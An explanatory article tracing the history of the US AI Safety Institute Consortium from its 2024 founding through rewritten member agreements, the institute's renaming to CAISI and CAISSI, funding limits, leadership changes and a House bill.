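# What happened to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium after the institute became CAISI

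## The consortium before 2025: members, agreements and planned work

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) was a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that worked with the US government on ways to measure and test artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, formed it in early 2024 as the partner of a new government unit, the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed that unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium kept its name until May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its scope.

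### NIST, the institute and the consortium

NIST is a measurement agency. *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a presentation by the agency's chief AI adviser, describes NIST's job as helping industry arrive at sound methods, metrics and standards. Before the consortium, its main work on AI was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI systems.

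The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. It staffed the institute with people from leading AI companies, universities and government, in offices in Washington and San Francisco. In June 2024 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented a plan for testing, guidance and research. The government would build its own capacity to test frontier models (the most capable AI models at the time), starting with abilities that could threaten national security, and would give the developers feedback.

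The consortium consisted of outside organisations under contract. NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*, slides from a November 2023 meeting for prospective members, lists it as one of the institute's three "pillars", alongside research and implementation, with working groups, scientific collaboration and draft standards as its activities. Membership was separate from any deal over access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI both joined the consortium at the start, but each signed its own memorandum with the institute later in 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, those memoranda set the terms on which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release.

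The consortium formally sat under the institute but also drew on government scientists from elsewhere in NIST. Staff of the AI Innovation Lab worked with the members too, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024).

### From the founding notice to the first members

The founding document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice of 2 November 2023 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NIST used it to invite any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models to help create "a new measurement science" for safe and trustworthy AI. NIST said it needed better ways to evaluate and validate AI systems to put its existing framework for managing AI risks to use.

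NIST listed nine jobs for the consortium. Members would help to develop:

1. guidelines and best practices from which industry standards could grow;
2. guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially where a capability could cause harm;
3. secure development practices for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content;
4. testing environments;
5. methods for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) and for machine learning that preserves privacy;
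6. tools for authenticating digital content;
7. guidance on the skills that AI workers need;
8. a better understanding of how people make sense of AI and engage with it;
9. guidance on how the various parties in an AI system's life cycle depend on one another.

In a press release the same day, NIST (2023) asked for letters of interest by 2 December. It ended up accepting letters until 15 January 2024 and received more than 600, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

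Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members. She said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* that President Biden wanted the department both to set safety standards and to protect American innovation, and that the consortium would help with both. NIST called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams to date, though its membership was much broader than testing teams.

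The first list, which NIST published as the "inaugural cohort", shows how broad:

| Kind of member | Examples from the February 2024 list |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chip makers | AMD, Intel, NVIDIA |
| Companies in other industries | Bank of America, BP, Deere & Company, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer |
| Consultants and auditors | BABL AI, Deloitte, KPMG |
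| Universities | Carnegie Mellon, Ohio State, Princeton |
| AI safety research groups | Apollo Research, Center for AI Safety, METR, Redwood Research |
| Civil rights and privacy groups | Electronic Privacy Information Center, National Fair Housing Alliance, UnidosUS |
| Trade and labour bodies | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Information Technology Industry Council |
| Public bodies | California Department of Technology, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, New York Public Library |

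The list gives only a rough count of members. It includes Humane Intelligence twice and marks five members as "provisional" without defining the term. It also omits at least one provisional member. A research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign dated its provisional membership to 8 February 2024, according to Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*, but the university is not on the list.

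By June 2024 the total was more than 280, according to Tabassi, and by December it was more than 290, according to NIST. NIST had stopped accepting new letters, so most of the growth probably came from organisations that had applied by January and were still waiting for an answer or for their paperwork.

### How the agreement worked

Most members joined by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under this type of contract, which Congress defined in the U.S. Code, one or more federal laboratories and one or more outside parties agree to put resources into "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission. Both sides can provide staff, services, facilities, equipment or intellectual property. The outside parties can also provide money, but the government cannot give money to them. A laboratory can sign with companies, universities, foundations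 and other nonprofits, state and local governments, and other federal agencies, so one contract could suit the consortium's mixed membership.

To join the consortium, an organisation first submitted a letter of interest. The NIST notice required the letter to name a contact and describe the organisation's intended role, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. The letter was not to include proprietary information, because NIST would not treat the contents as confidential.

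NIST then chose among the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It did not announce a scoring system or reserve places for particular kinds of member. NIST received more than 600 letters, and the first cohort had just over 200 members, but many of the other applicants were still waiting for a decision then, so a rejection rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

Selected organisations signed a CRADA based on a NIST template. NIST stated in its workshop slides that "everyone signs the same one", so the basic terms would be the same whatever an organisation's size. An organisation legally barred from signing a CRADA could still take part under a separate agreement, if NIST allowed it.

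Members mainly contributed expertise, in fields ranging from red-teaming and AI fairness to psychometrics and economic analysis. NIST also asked for models, data, products, infrastructure to support projects, and space to host researchers and workshops. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, planned to offer computing resources and its open-source safety and security tools, according to The Fast Mode's *NVIDIA Joins Newly Launched Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*.

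In return, a member got a place in the working groups, a part in joint research, and a chance to influence guidance that its own industry might later adopt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, wrote in *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member* that processes involving many kinds of stakeholders are vital to safe AI.

CRADAs also carry standard legal benefits, which NIST describes in its general guide, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009). Each party may own what its employees invent, and the outside party gets the first option to license inventions that NIST staff make during the project, whether alone or jointly. NIST can also keep proprietary information and some project results from disclosure for up to five years. The consortium's version may have differed in detail from these usual terms.

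The founding notice does not mention a membership fee, but the CRADA statute lets a laboratory accept money from its partners.

It is also unclear whether the original agreement had an end date. In the notice, NIST set none for the consortium and wrote of "a lasting approach" to joint research, but an individual agreement could still have had a fixed term. The notice did not include the contract template, which NIST offered to qualifying applicants. In July 2026, NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it had sent new paperwork to original members "with active CRADAs", which suggests that some agreements had ended, by expiry or otherwise.

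NIST could later change the consortium's purpose by sending members an amendment to their contracts. A CRADA has to specify the research it covers, so a new research programme requires new contract text. NIST needed no new legislation or formal rule-making process, because it had set the consortium up through a notice and a set of contracts rather than a dedicated act of Congress or a regulation. Because the contracts followed a common template, one draft amendment could serve for nearly every member. NIST still needed the members' consent, since each organisation had to decide whether to sign. For the 2026 changes, NIST asked for the signature of someone with the legal authority to bind the member.

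### Executive Order 14110 and the working groups

The consortium's early agenda came largely from the White House. On 30 October 2023, three days before NIST's notice appeared, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Under Section 4.1, the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, had to produce a set of guidelines within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. Several of the tasks concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

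NIST's guidelines were to be voluntary, but one was tied to a legal duty. Section 4.2 of the order required the Commerce Department to make companies developing such models report the results of their red-team tests, and to base that reporting on NIST's red-teaming guidance once it existed. A consortium member working on red-teaming might therefore be helping to shape guidance that AI developers would have to use in their reports.

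NIST did not start with the groups it ended up with. At the November 2023 workshop it proposed four: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. By June 2024 there were five. Red-teaming, which had been part of the evaluation group's brief, now had its own group. Safety and security was new, and society and technology had gone. Tabassi described the purpose of the five as to "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of the order, and they do line up with its tasks quite closely:

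| Working group | Closest task in Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | A companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI |
| Synthetic content | A report on ways to authenticate, label and detect AI-generated material |
| Capability evaluations | Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially harmful ones |
| Red-teaming | Guidelines for developers' red-team tests |
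| Safety and security | Secure software practices, and guidelines for managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models |

The working groups match NIST's tasks under the executive order more closely than the nine jobs in the founding notice did. The last three of those jobs (workforce skills, how people engage with AI, and relations between the parties in a system's life cycle) are not among the tasks in *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), NIST's summary of its duties under the order, and none of them got its own working group.

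The consortium had no dedicated group for some of the tasks the order gave NIST. The agency released draft guidance on differential privacy, a mathematical technique for protecting personal data, in December 2023, before the consortium started work. For the task on synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, it made an agreement with a different research consortium, run by a nonprofit.

Members could sit on more than one group. Participants from the LF AI & Data Foundation, an open-source software organisation, joined all five.

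### The position in January 2025

By December 2024 NIST had published much of the guidance the order called for, some of it still in draft. That month the members met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland, to review the year's work and discuss research priorities for 2025. NIST gives the date as 7 December.

Members presented work on a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage the risks of generative AI. They also presented work on evaluating whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, including capability assessment and threat modelling, and on safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service. NIST lists these as "key developments" but gives few findings, so its account is better evidence of the groups' activity than of their achievements.

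Membership was closed at the time, and NIST expected to take new applications in 2025.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, note). This did not dissolve the consortium or end its members' contracts. NIST had cited existing statutes, including the CRADA law, as its legal authority, and had tied part of the work to its own Risk Management Framework, which predated Order 14110. But in the founding notice, NIST had also described the project as "in service of the priorities and taskings" of that order, and all five working groups now matched tasks that the White House had withdrawn.

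## The members' agreement rewritten in March 2025

NIST had written the consortium members' contracts partly to carry out Executive Order 14110, and those contracts were still in place after President Trump revoked the order. NIST sent the members a new version in early March 2025, about six weeks after the revocation and three months before the Trump administration renamed the institute. This was the first change under the new administration known to have reached the members directly.

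### From Executive Order 14110 to Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked the Biden order without discussing it. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as one of 78 orders and memoranda, between an order on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The reasons Trump gave at the top of the document concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI. He also instructed two White House policy directors to review everything the government had done under the listed orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

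Trump set out the replacement policy on 23 January in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order is little more than a page long and contains none of the detailed assignments that Biden had given NIST. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead, but the order, which defines AI, does not define ideological bias.

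The order does not mention NIST or the consortium, but Section 5 was clearly relevant to both. It required three senior White House advisers to review all actions taken under Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or might obstruct it. The heads of the responsible agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Section 4 gave the same advisers 180 days to produce an action plan, which the White House released in July 2025.

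NIST therefore rewrote the agreement when it had the president's statement of aims but no detailed programme. The consortium was an obvious candidate for the Section 5 review because NIST had described it as serving Order 14110. However, there is no public record that the reviewers asked for this change, and NIST may have made it before anyone asked.

### What NIST changed

Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent members an updated version of their CRADA (*Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*, 2025).

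NIST has not published a side-by-side comparison of the old and new agreements. The best official guide to the earlier wording is NIST's founding notice of November 2023, which listed 17 fields of expertise that members might contribute. The table combines that notice with Wired's account of the two agreements.

| Subject | Earlier wording | March 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Skills expected of members | Included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | All three removed |
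| Bias | Technical work to find and fix discriminatory model behaviour related to gender, race, age or wealth | Removed; members asked to give priority to "reducing ideological bias" |
| Digital content | Tools for authenticating content and tracking its origin; labelling of synthetic content | Removed |
| National aims | A measurement science for safe and trustworthy AI | Added emphasis on economic competitiveness, and on testing tools to strengthen America's global position in AI |

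The deletions on digital content removed any mention of work such as watermarking and detecting AI-generated images, which some members may have joined the consortium to do. Authentication was one of the nine tasks listed in the founding notice, and one of the five working groups dealt only with synthetic content.

NIST wanted members to reduce ideological bias in order to "enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which repeats two of the three aims in Executive Order 14179. "Human flourishing" goes back to the 2024 Republican platform, adopted less than a year before the new agreement. The platform, which The National (2026) quotes, promised to repeal Biden's order and to support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing".

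The Associated Press partly corroborated Wired's account. In *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), published in late April, Matt O'Brien quoted from a document that the AP had obtained itself. He called it an "appeal for collaboration with outside researchers" and did not name the consortium. But he reported the same three deletions and quoted the same new language on ideological bias, so it was very probably the same agreement. Wired is the only source for the changes on discriminatory behaviour, digital content and America's global position.

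The regulatory news service MLex also published Whitford's (2025) *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* on 11 April. Whitford reported that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners, raising questions about how NIST would study and evaluate powerful AI systems.

NIST's later recruitment material fits these reports. Its page for new applicants, last updated in October 2026, lists 11 fields of expertise. Safety, responsible AI and fairness are missing. So are trustworthy AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, which examine a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. NIST has added security vulnerabilities and kept explainability, workforce skills, psychometrics and economic analysis from 2023. Because the page is so much later than the agreement,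 it cannot show which of the other fields NIST had already dropped by March 2025. The page also doesn't mention ideological bias, the most contested addition of 2025.

### What the new wording could and could not do

The rewritten CRADA changed what NIST asked of members and what its own scientists would work on with them, but it gave NIST no authority over members' other research. For example, a university group that studied discrimination in mortgage lending could continue that work with its own staff and money and publish its findings. NIST paid members nothing under the CRADA, so it had no grant to withdraw. Neither Wired nor the Associated Press reported a clause that barred members from studying safety or fairness.

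Members stood to lose influence over NIST's guidance. Fairness researchers could still publish elsewhere, but NIST no longer invited them to contribute that expertise. The change probably mattered most to members such as the National Fair Housing Alliance and UnidosUS, whose knowledge of discrimination was a large part of what they had to offer. The loss was smaller for an AI developer with hundreds of its own researchers.

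Some technical work also continued to appear under the consortium's name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites *Lessons learned from the consortium*, a NIST text from August 2025 written jointly by the renamed institute and the consortium. It covers how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) use software tools. Members may have done the underlying work before the rewrite, so the text is only modest evidence of activity after it.

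Members also had stronger reasons than the new agreement to be careful about work on fairness. In March 2025, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies, according to the Associated Press. At least four of the five named companies belonged to the consortium. The committee was investigating past efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to curb "harmful and biased outputs", and its chair, Jim Jordan, wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pressed companies to censor lawful speech. The Trump administration had also cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants that touched on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A university would have had more reason to fear losing a grant than to worry about the agreement's wording. These other pressures make it hard to say how much the agreement contributed to any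 later drop in members' work on fairness.

### The administration's case against ideological bias

Trump and his officials argued that Biden's policies, and the companies' own efforts at fairness, had built a political agenda into AI systems. Their favourite example was Google's Gemini, whose image generator responded in early 2024 to a request for America's founding fathers with pictures of men who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American. Google apologised and temporarily withdrew the feature. Vice President JD Vance cited the episode at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, a few weeks before NIST sent out the new agreement. He promised that American AI systems would be "free from ideological bias" and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

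In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, criticized Biden's AI policies more broadly, saying they had been "promoting social divisions and redistribution in the name of equity". When the Associated Press asked what he meant, the administration supplied several quotations. One, from a Biden-era research strategy, was a warning that AI systems without proper controls can amplify or perpetuate inequitable outcomes.

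The Gemini episode is much better evidence than the quotation. Google tried to make its images more diverse and produced historically false pictures, an accuracy failure that an evaluation ought to catch. But the quotation, which comes from the research strategy, is a factual claim with a good deal of support. The Associated Press cites wrongful arrests of Black men after false facial recognition matches, and a study in which image generators asked for a surgeon produced a white man about 98% of the time. In 2019, government scientists under the first Trump administration found that facial recognition performed unevenly by race, gender or age.

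Gemini's history supports both sides. Google's research had shown that its image tools favoured lighter-skinned faces and men when asked to depict people in various professions. The company added safeguards to correct that bias, but overcorrected. Testing for only one of these faults would have missed the other.

This argument explains the deletion of "AI fairness" better than the deletion of "AI safety". The consortium's safety work included testing whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, which has little to do with social agendas, and national security was one of the new order's aims. NIST more likely dropped "AI safety" because the administration counted Biden's safety policies among the barriers that the order, titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, was meant to remove. Neither news report specifically explains the deletion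 of "AI safety".

### The objections

Wired quoted a researcher who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal and whose organisation worked with the institute. The researcher thought the deletions showed what the administration no longer valued, and argued that ordinary users would suffer because algorithms that discriminated by income or other characteristics might go unchecked. A second researcher, who had worked with the institute, asked what it even meant for humans to flourish.

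Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, was less surprised. She told Wired that the changes came more or less directly from the White House, and that the plan had to be rewritten to continue at all. If she is right, NIST gave up some of the consortium's language to save the rest. This is plausible given the review under Section 5, but it is Biderman's interpretation, not an account of NIST's deliberations.

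The first researcher's prediction is hard to test because NIST's guidance was voluntary and companies have commercial reasons to make products that work for everyone. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist whose skin tone scale Google adopted, told the Associated Press that Google's wish to sell in India, China and Africa made that work "kind of DEI-immune". He worried more that new projects could lose funding as the political mood shifted and companies hurried to market.

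Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office under Biden, questioned the distinction the new wording relied on. She argued that calling an AI system ideologically biased means accepting that a system's data and design can bias its results, as researchers on algorithmic discrimination had said for years. The two camps could in principle have shared methods, but Nelson thought this "quite unlikely" in practice because each would treat its own kind of bias as a separate problem.

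Ideological bias is also hard for a measurement agency to test for. A test for discrimination can compare error rates or loan approvals between groups of people, but ideological bias has no comparably settled measure, and Trump's January order did not offer one. In July 2025 he signed another order, on AI that the federal government buys. According to Michigan Public (2025), partisan bias in that order meant DEI, critical race theory and "transgenderism". Those examples all lean in one political direction, so they are little help in testing a model for slant of every kind.

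According to the NOTUS article *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban*, the government's main purchasing agency then spent about a year trying to write the idea into contract language, and companies called the resulting requirement for "unbiased" systems technically "infeasible". More than a year earlier, NIST had asked the consortium's members to work on the same problem.

The priorities in the members' agreement appeared in wider federal policy four months later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as Fortune (2025) reported. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, criticised the plan's approach to bias as sounding like top-down censorship.

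### NIST's response and the members' choice

NIST does not appear to have publicly answered the objections. The Associated Press article contains no comment from the agency. When NIST explained the consortium's history to members in July 2026, it mentioned the founding notice of 2023 and the new notice of May 2026 but not the March 2025 agreement.

NIST needed each member's consent to the rewritten agreement but has not published how many signed, so it is hard to tell how widely the new text ever applied. It also has not said what happened to any members that declined, or whether they could continue under the old wording.

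No news report names a member that refused to sign or left because of the changes, but this is weak evidence that none did. NIST has not released records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, so a member could have withdrawn without outsiders noticing. A member that disliked the new terms could also have signed and then contributed little. Members who objected had reason not to say so openly (Wired's source spoke anonymously), and the 2026 amendment has since restricted what any member may say publicly about the consortium.

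## The institute that ran the consortium: new names, new mission, few resources

The consortium depended heavily on the institute's staff and direction. When NIST sent members the rewritten agreement in March 2025, the institute had just lost its director and its employees were expecting mass dismissals.

### Elizabeth Kelly's departure and the threatened cuts

Elizabeth Kelly announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving the institute. She wrote on LinkedIn that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). NIST had no permanent director at the time because Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute.

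On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 probationary employees, about one in seven of its staff. Probation in US agencies usually lasts for the first year in a job. The institute was little more than a year old and most of its staff were still on probation, so Meyer thought the cuts might end it. Axios already described it as "gutted", but gave figures only for postdoctoral researchers and the staff of a semiconductor subsidy programme, not for the institute.

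Both articles appeared before the dismissals, so they are evidence of what people at NIST expected but don't show how many of the institute's employees lost their jobs. The worst fear did not come true, because the institute survived and was still evaluating AI models in 2026, though it may have shrunk a good deal. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentioned departures from the centre without counting them.

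Several advocacy groups criticized the reported plan. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argued that the cuts would save very little money and do immense harm to national security. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called them "a gift to China". The cuts also seemed inconsistent with the views of Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate confirmed as Commerce Secretary on the day the news broke. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted the world to follow American standards.

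### The announcement of 3 June 2025

The administration seems to have settled on the institute's new name quite late. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Lutnick announced a name without "safety" in it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

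Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported. This is a strange way to describe the institute's work, since its guidance was voluntary. He also said CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems stayed secure under the government's national security standards.

The Commerce Department gave CAISI six duties:

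1. write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
2. make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons;
3. assess what American and adversary AI systems can do, how widely foreign systems are spreading, and the state of international competition;
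4. look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
5. coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and with the White House science office;
6. represent US interests abroad, by opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and working for US dominance of international AI standards.

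The consortium does not appear in the six duties or in MeriTalk's account of the announcement. The closest reference is the department's general statement that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and "collaborative research". A consortium could help with that work and with the voluntary standards in the first duty, but CAISI could carry out all six duties through its own staff and agreements with individual companies. The statement also refers only to industry, although the consortium's membership was much broader.

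CAISI stayed inside NIST, where many senior posts had no permanent holder. Slides from June 2025 list acting heads for finance, the legal office and the standards coordination office, among others (NIST, 2025).

### Did the mission change?

Carson, who had condemned the planned cuts in February, welcomed the June announcement. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him calling it a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". He credited bipartisan support with keeping the work going, and the administration with understanding that innovation and security depend on each other. He added that Congress still had to give CAISI enough money and authority to do the job.

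The list of duties gives him a good deal of support. Kelly's 2024 plan had also started with abilities that could threaten national security, and the institute had already signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who tested whether models could help with biological weapons could have continued much the same work after 3 June.

Others thought the administration had demoted safety. *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, Robertson's report for The Verge, described the change as a shift away from overall safety, and its subheading highlighted the phrase about US dominance. The sixth duty, to oppose other countries' regulations, is the best evidence for this view. That is a job for trade negotiators, and it could put the agency in an awkward position if it found a danger in American models. The third duty, on international competition, also has little to do with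 whether a system is safe to use.

Britain had made a similar change a few months earlier. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or AI-generated disinformation, as Meyer reported. The US announcement did not explicitly rule out such work, but the six duties do not mention discrimination, synthetic content or trustworthy AI.

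Carson's reading therefore fits the institute's testing of frontier models better than it fits the consortium. Two of the consortium's five working groups covered synthetic content and generative AI risk management, and neither subject appears by name among CAISI's duties. NIST had already cut digital content from the members' agreement in March, so members expected the change before the June list confirmed it.

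### Two directors in four months

CAISI's leadership was especially unstable in 2026. Collin Burns became director in April and lasted four days. The Hill reported that the White House pushed him out because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but gave no reason, though The Hill reported that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

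These changes came at a bad time for the consortium. NIST renamed and relaunched it on 29 May, during Fall's three months in charge, and was still explaining the amended agreements to members in July. An organisation deciding that month whether to sign could not have known who would lead CAISI by the autumn, or what that person would want from members.

### A budget of $10 million

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, as ABC News reported, although the United States has a far larger AI industry. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was among those asking policymakers to increase CAISI's funding.

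Ten million dollars has to pay for specialist staff and six broad duties. Coordinating a consortium of more than 290 organisations also takes staff time. NIST could draw on scientists from its other laboratories, as it had in 2024. Otherwise, working on the consortium left CAISI's staff less time to test models.

### The halt in published evaluations

CAISI published regularly in the first half of 2026. NIST listed an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, along with new agreements with a nonprofit and another federal agency. CAISI then assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In late November, that assessment was still the news item on NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

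Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, according to ABC News. The halt therefore probably began in the summer, around the time Fall resigned, but there is no good evidence that one caused the other. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The centre may well have continued testing without publishing the results. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described it as part of the administration's system for testing frontier models before release. But outside researchers, including those in the consortium, cannot check the centre's methods or build on its findings unless it publishes them. NIST had set up the consortium to develop a shared science of measurement, so the lack of publication is a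 larger loss for its members than for a company that receives its own test results in private.

### Reporting to the White House

By October, the White House was planning to take a more direct part in running the centre. Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration would move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

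A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. There had already been signs that the White House and CAISI were not working closely. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved, according to a CNBC report that PYMNTS cited.

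The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are compatible, since informal reporting could have been the first step in the planned move or a substitute for it. Neither describes a legal transfer of the centre out of the Commerce Department.

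Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in this area. Supporters of closer ties expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

So far, there is more evidence for the critics' view. The centre stopped publishing some months after Lutnick's reported invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, and the White House had already removed one director. Neither event shows that anyone has changed a finding. The hoped-for money had not arrived by November, when the centre's allocation was still $10 million, but the new reporting line was only a few weeks old and could hardly have affected an annual budget.

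### "Super intelligence" and the third name

The institute's third name came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his followers on social media, who preferred "Super Intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

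AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. The order uses it for anything that already counts as artificial intelligence under US law, so a simple program that recommends films could qualify. It gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) between 29 September, the date of the order, and 12 October, by which time Reuters was using the new name. The change may have come early in that period, because NIST last edited its general AI web page, now titled *Super intelligence*, on 30 September.

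The official duties barely changed with the new name. NIST lists the same six, with "SI" in place of "AI". The June 2025 list twice named the Information Technology Laboratory, the older part of NIST that does much of its AI measurement work, as CAISI's partner on standards. The new list refers only to "NIST staff", which is the only other notable change. Neither list mentions the consortium.

The order also did not require NIST to rewrite the members' contracts. Stanciuc reported that it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, which would cover the CRADAs. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department likewise left legal language and historical records unchanged when it applied the order to its emails, speeches and official titles.

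Agencies have used the new term inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the old and new terms on the same State Department web page, and "AI" in half of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement about super intelligence. CAISSI's own page also mixes old and new, with its new name and duties at the top but a "CAISI Assessment" as the latest news item below.

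### The House bill

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a firmer legal basis by writing it into law. The bill would also change "Standards" in the centre's name to "Security", making it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, still CAISI for short.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 figure, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate legislation. Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. Another of his amendments would have removed a cap on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both because he accepted that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured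 more money but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

The committee's vote sent the bill towards the full House, where Obernolte expected members to revisit the funding level. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Roll Call does not mention the consortium in its account of the bill, and legal protection for the centre would not by itself extend to the consortium.

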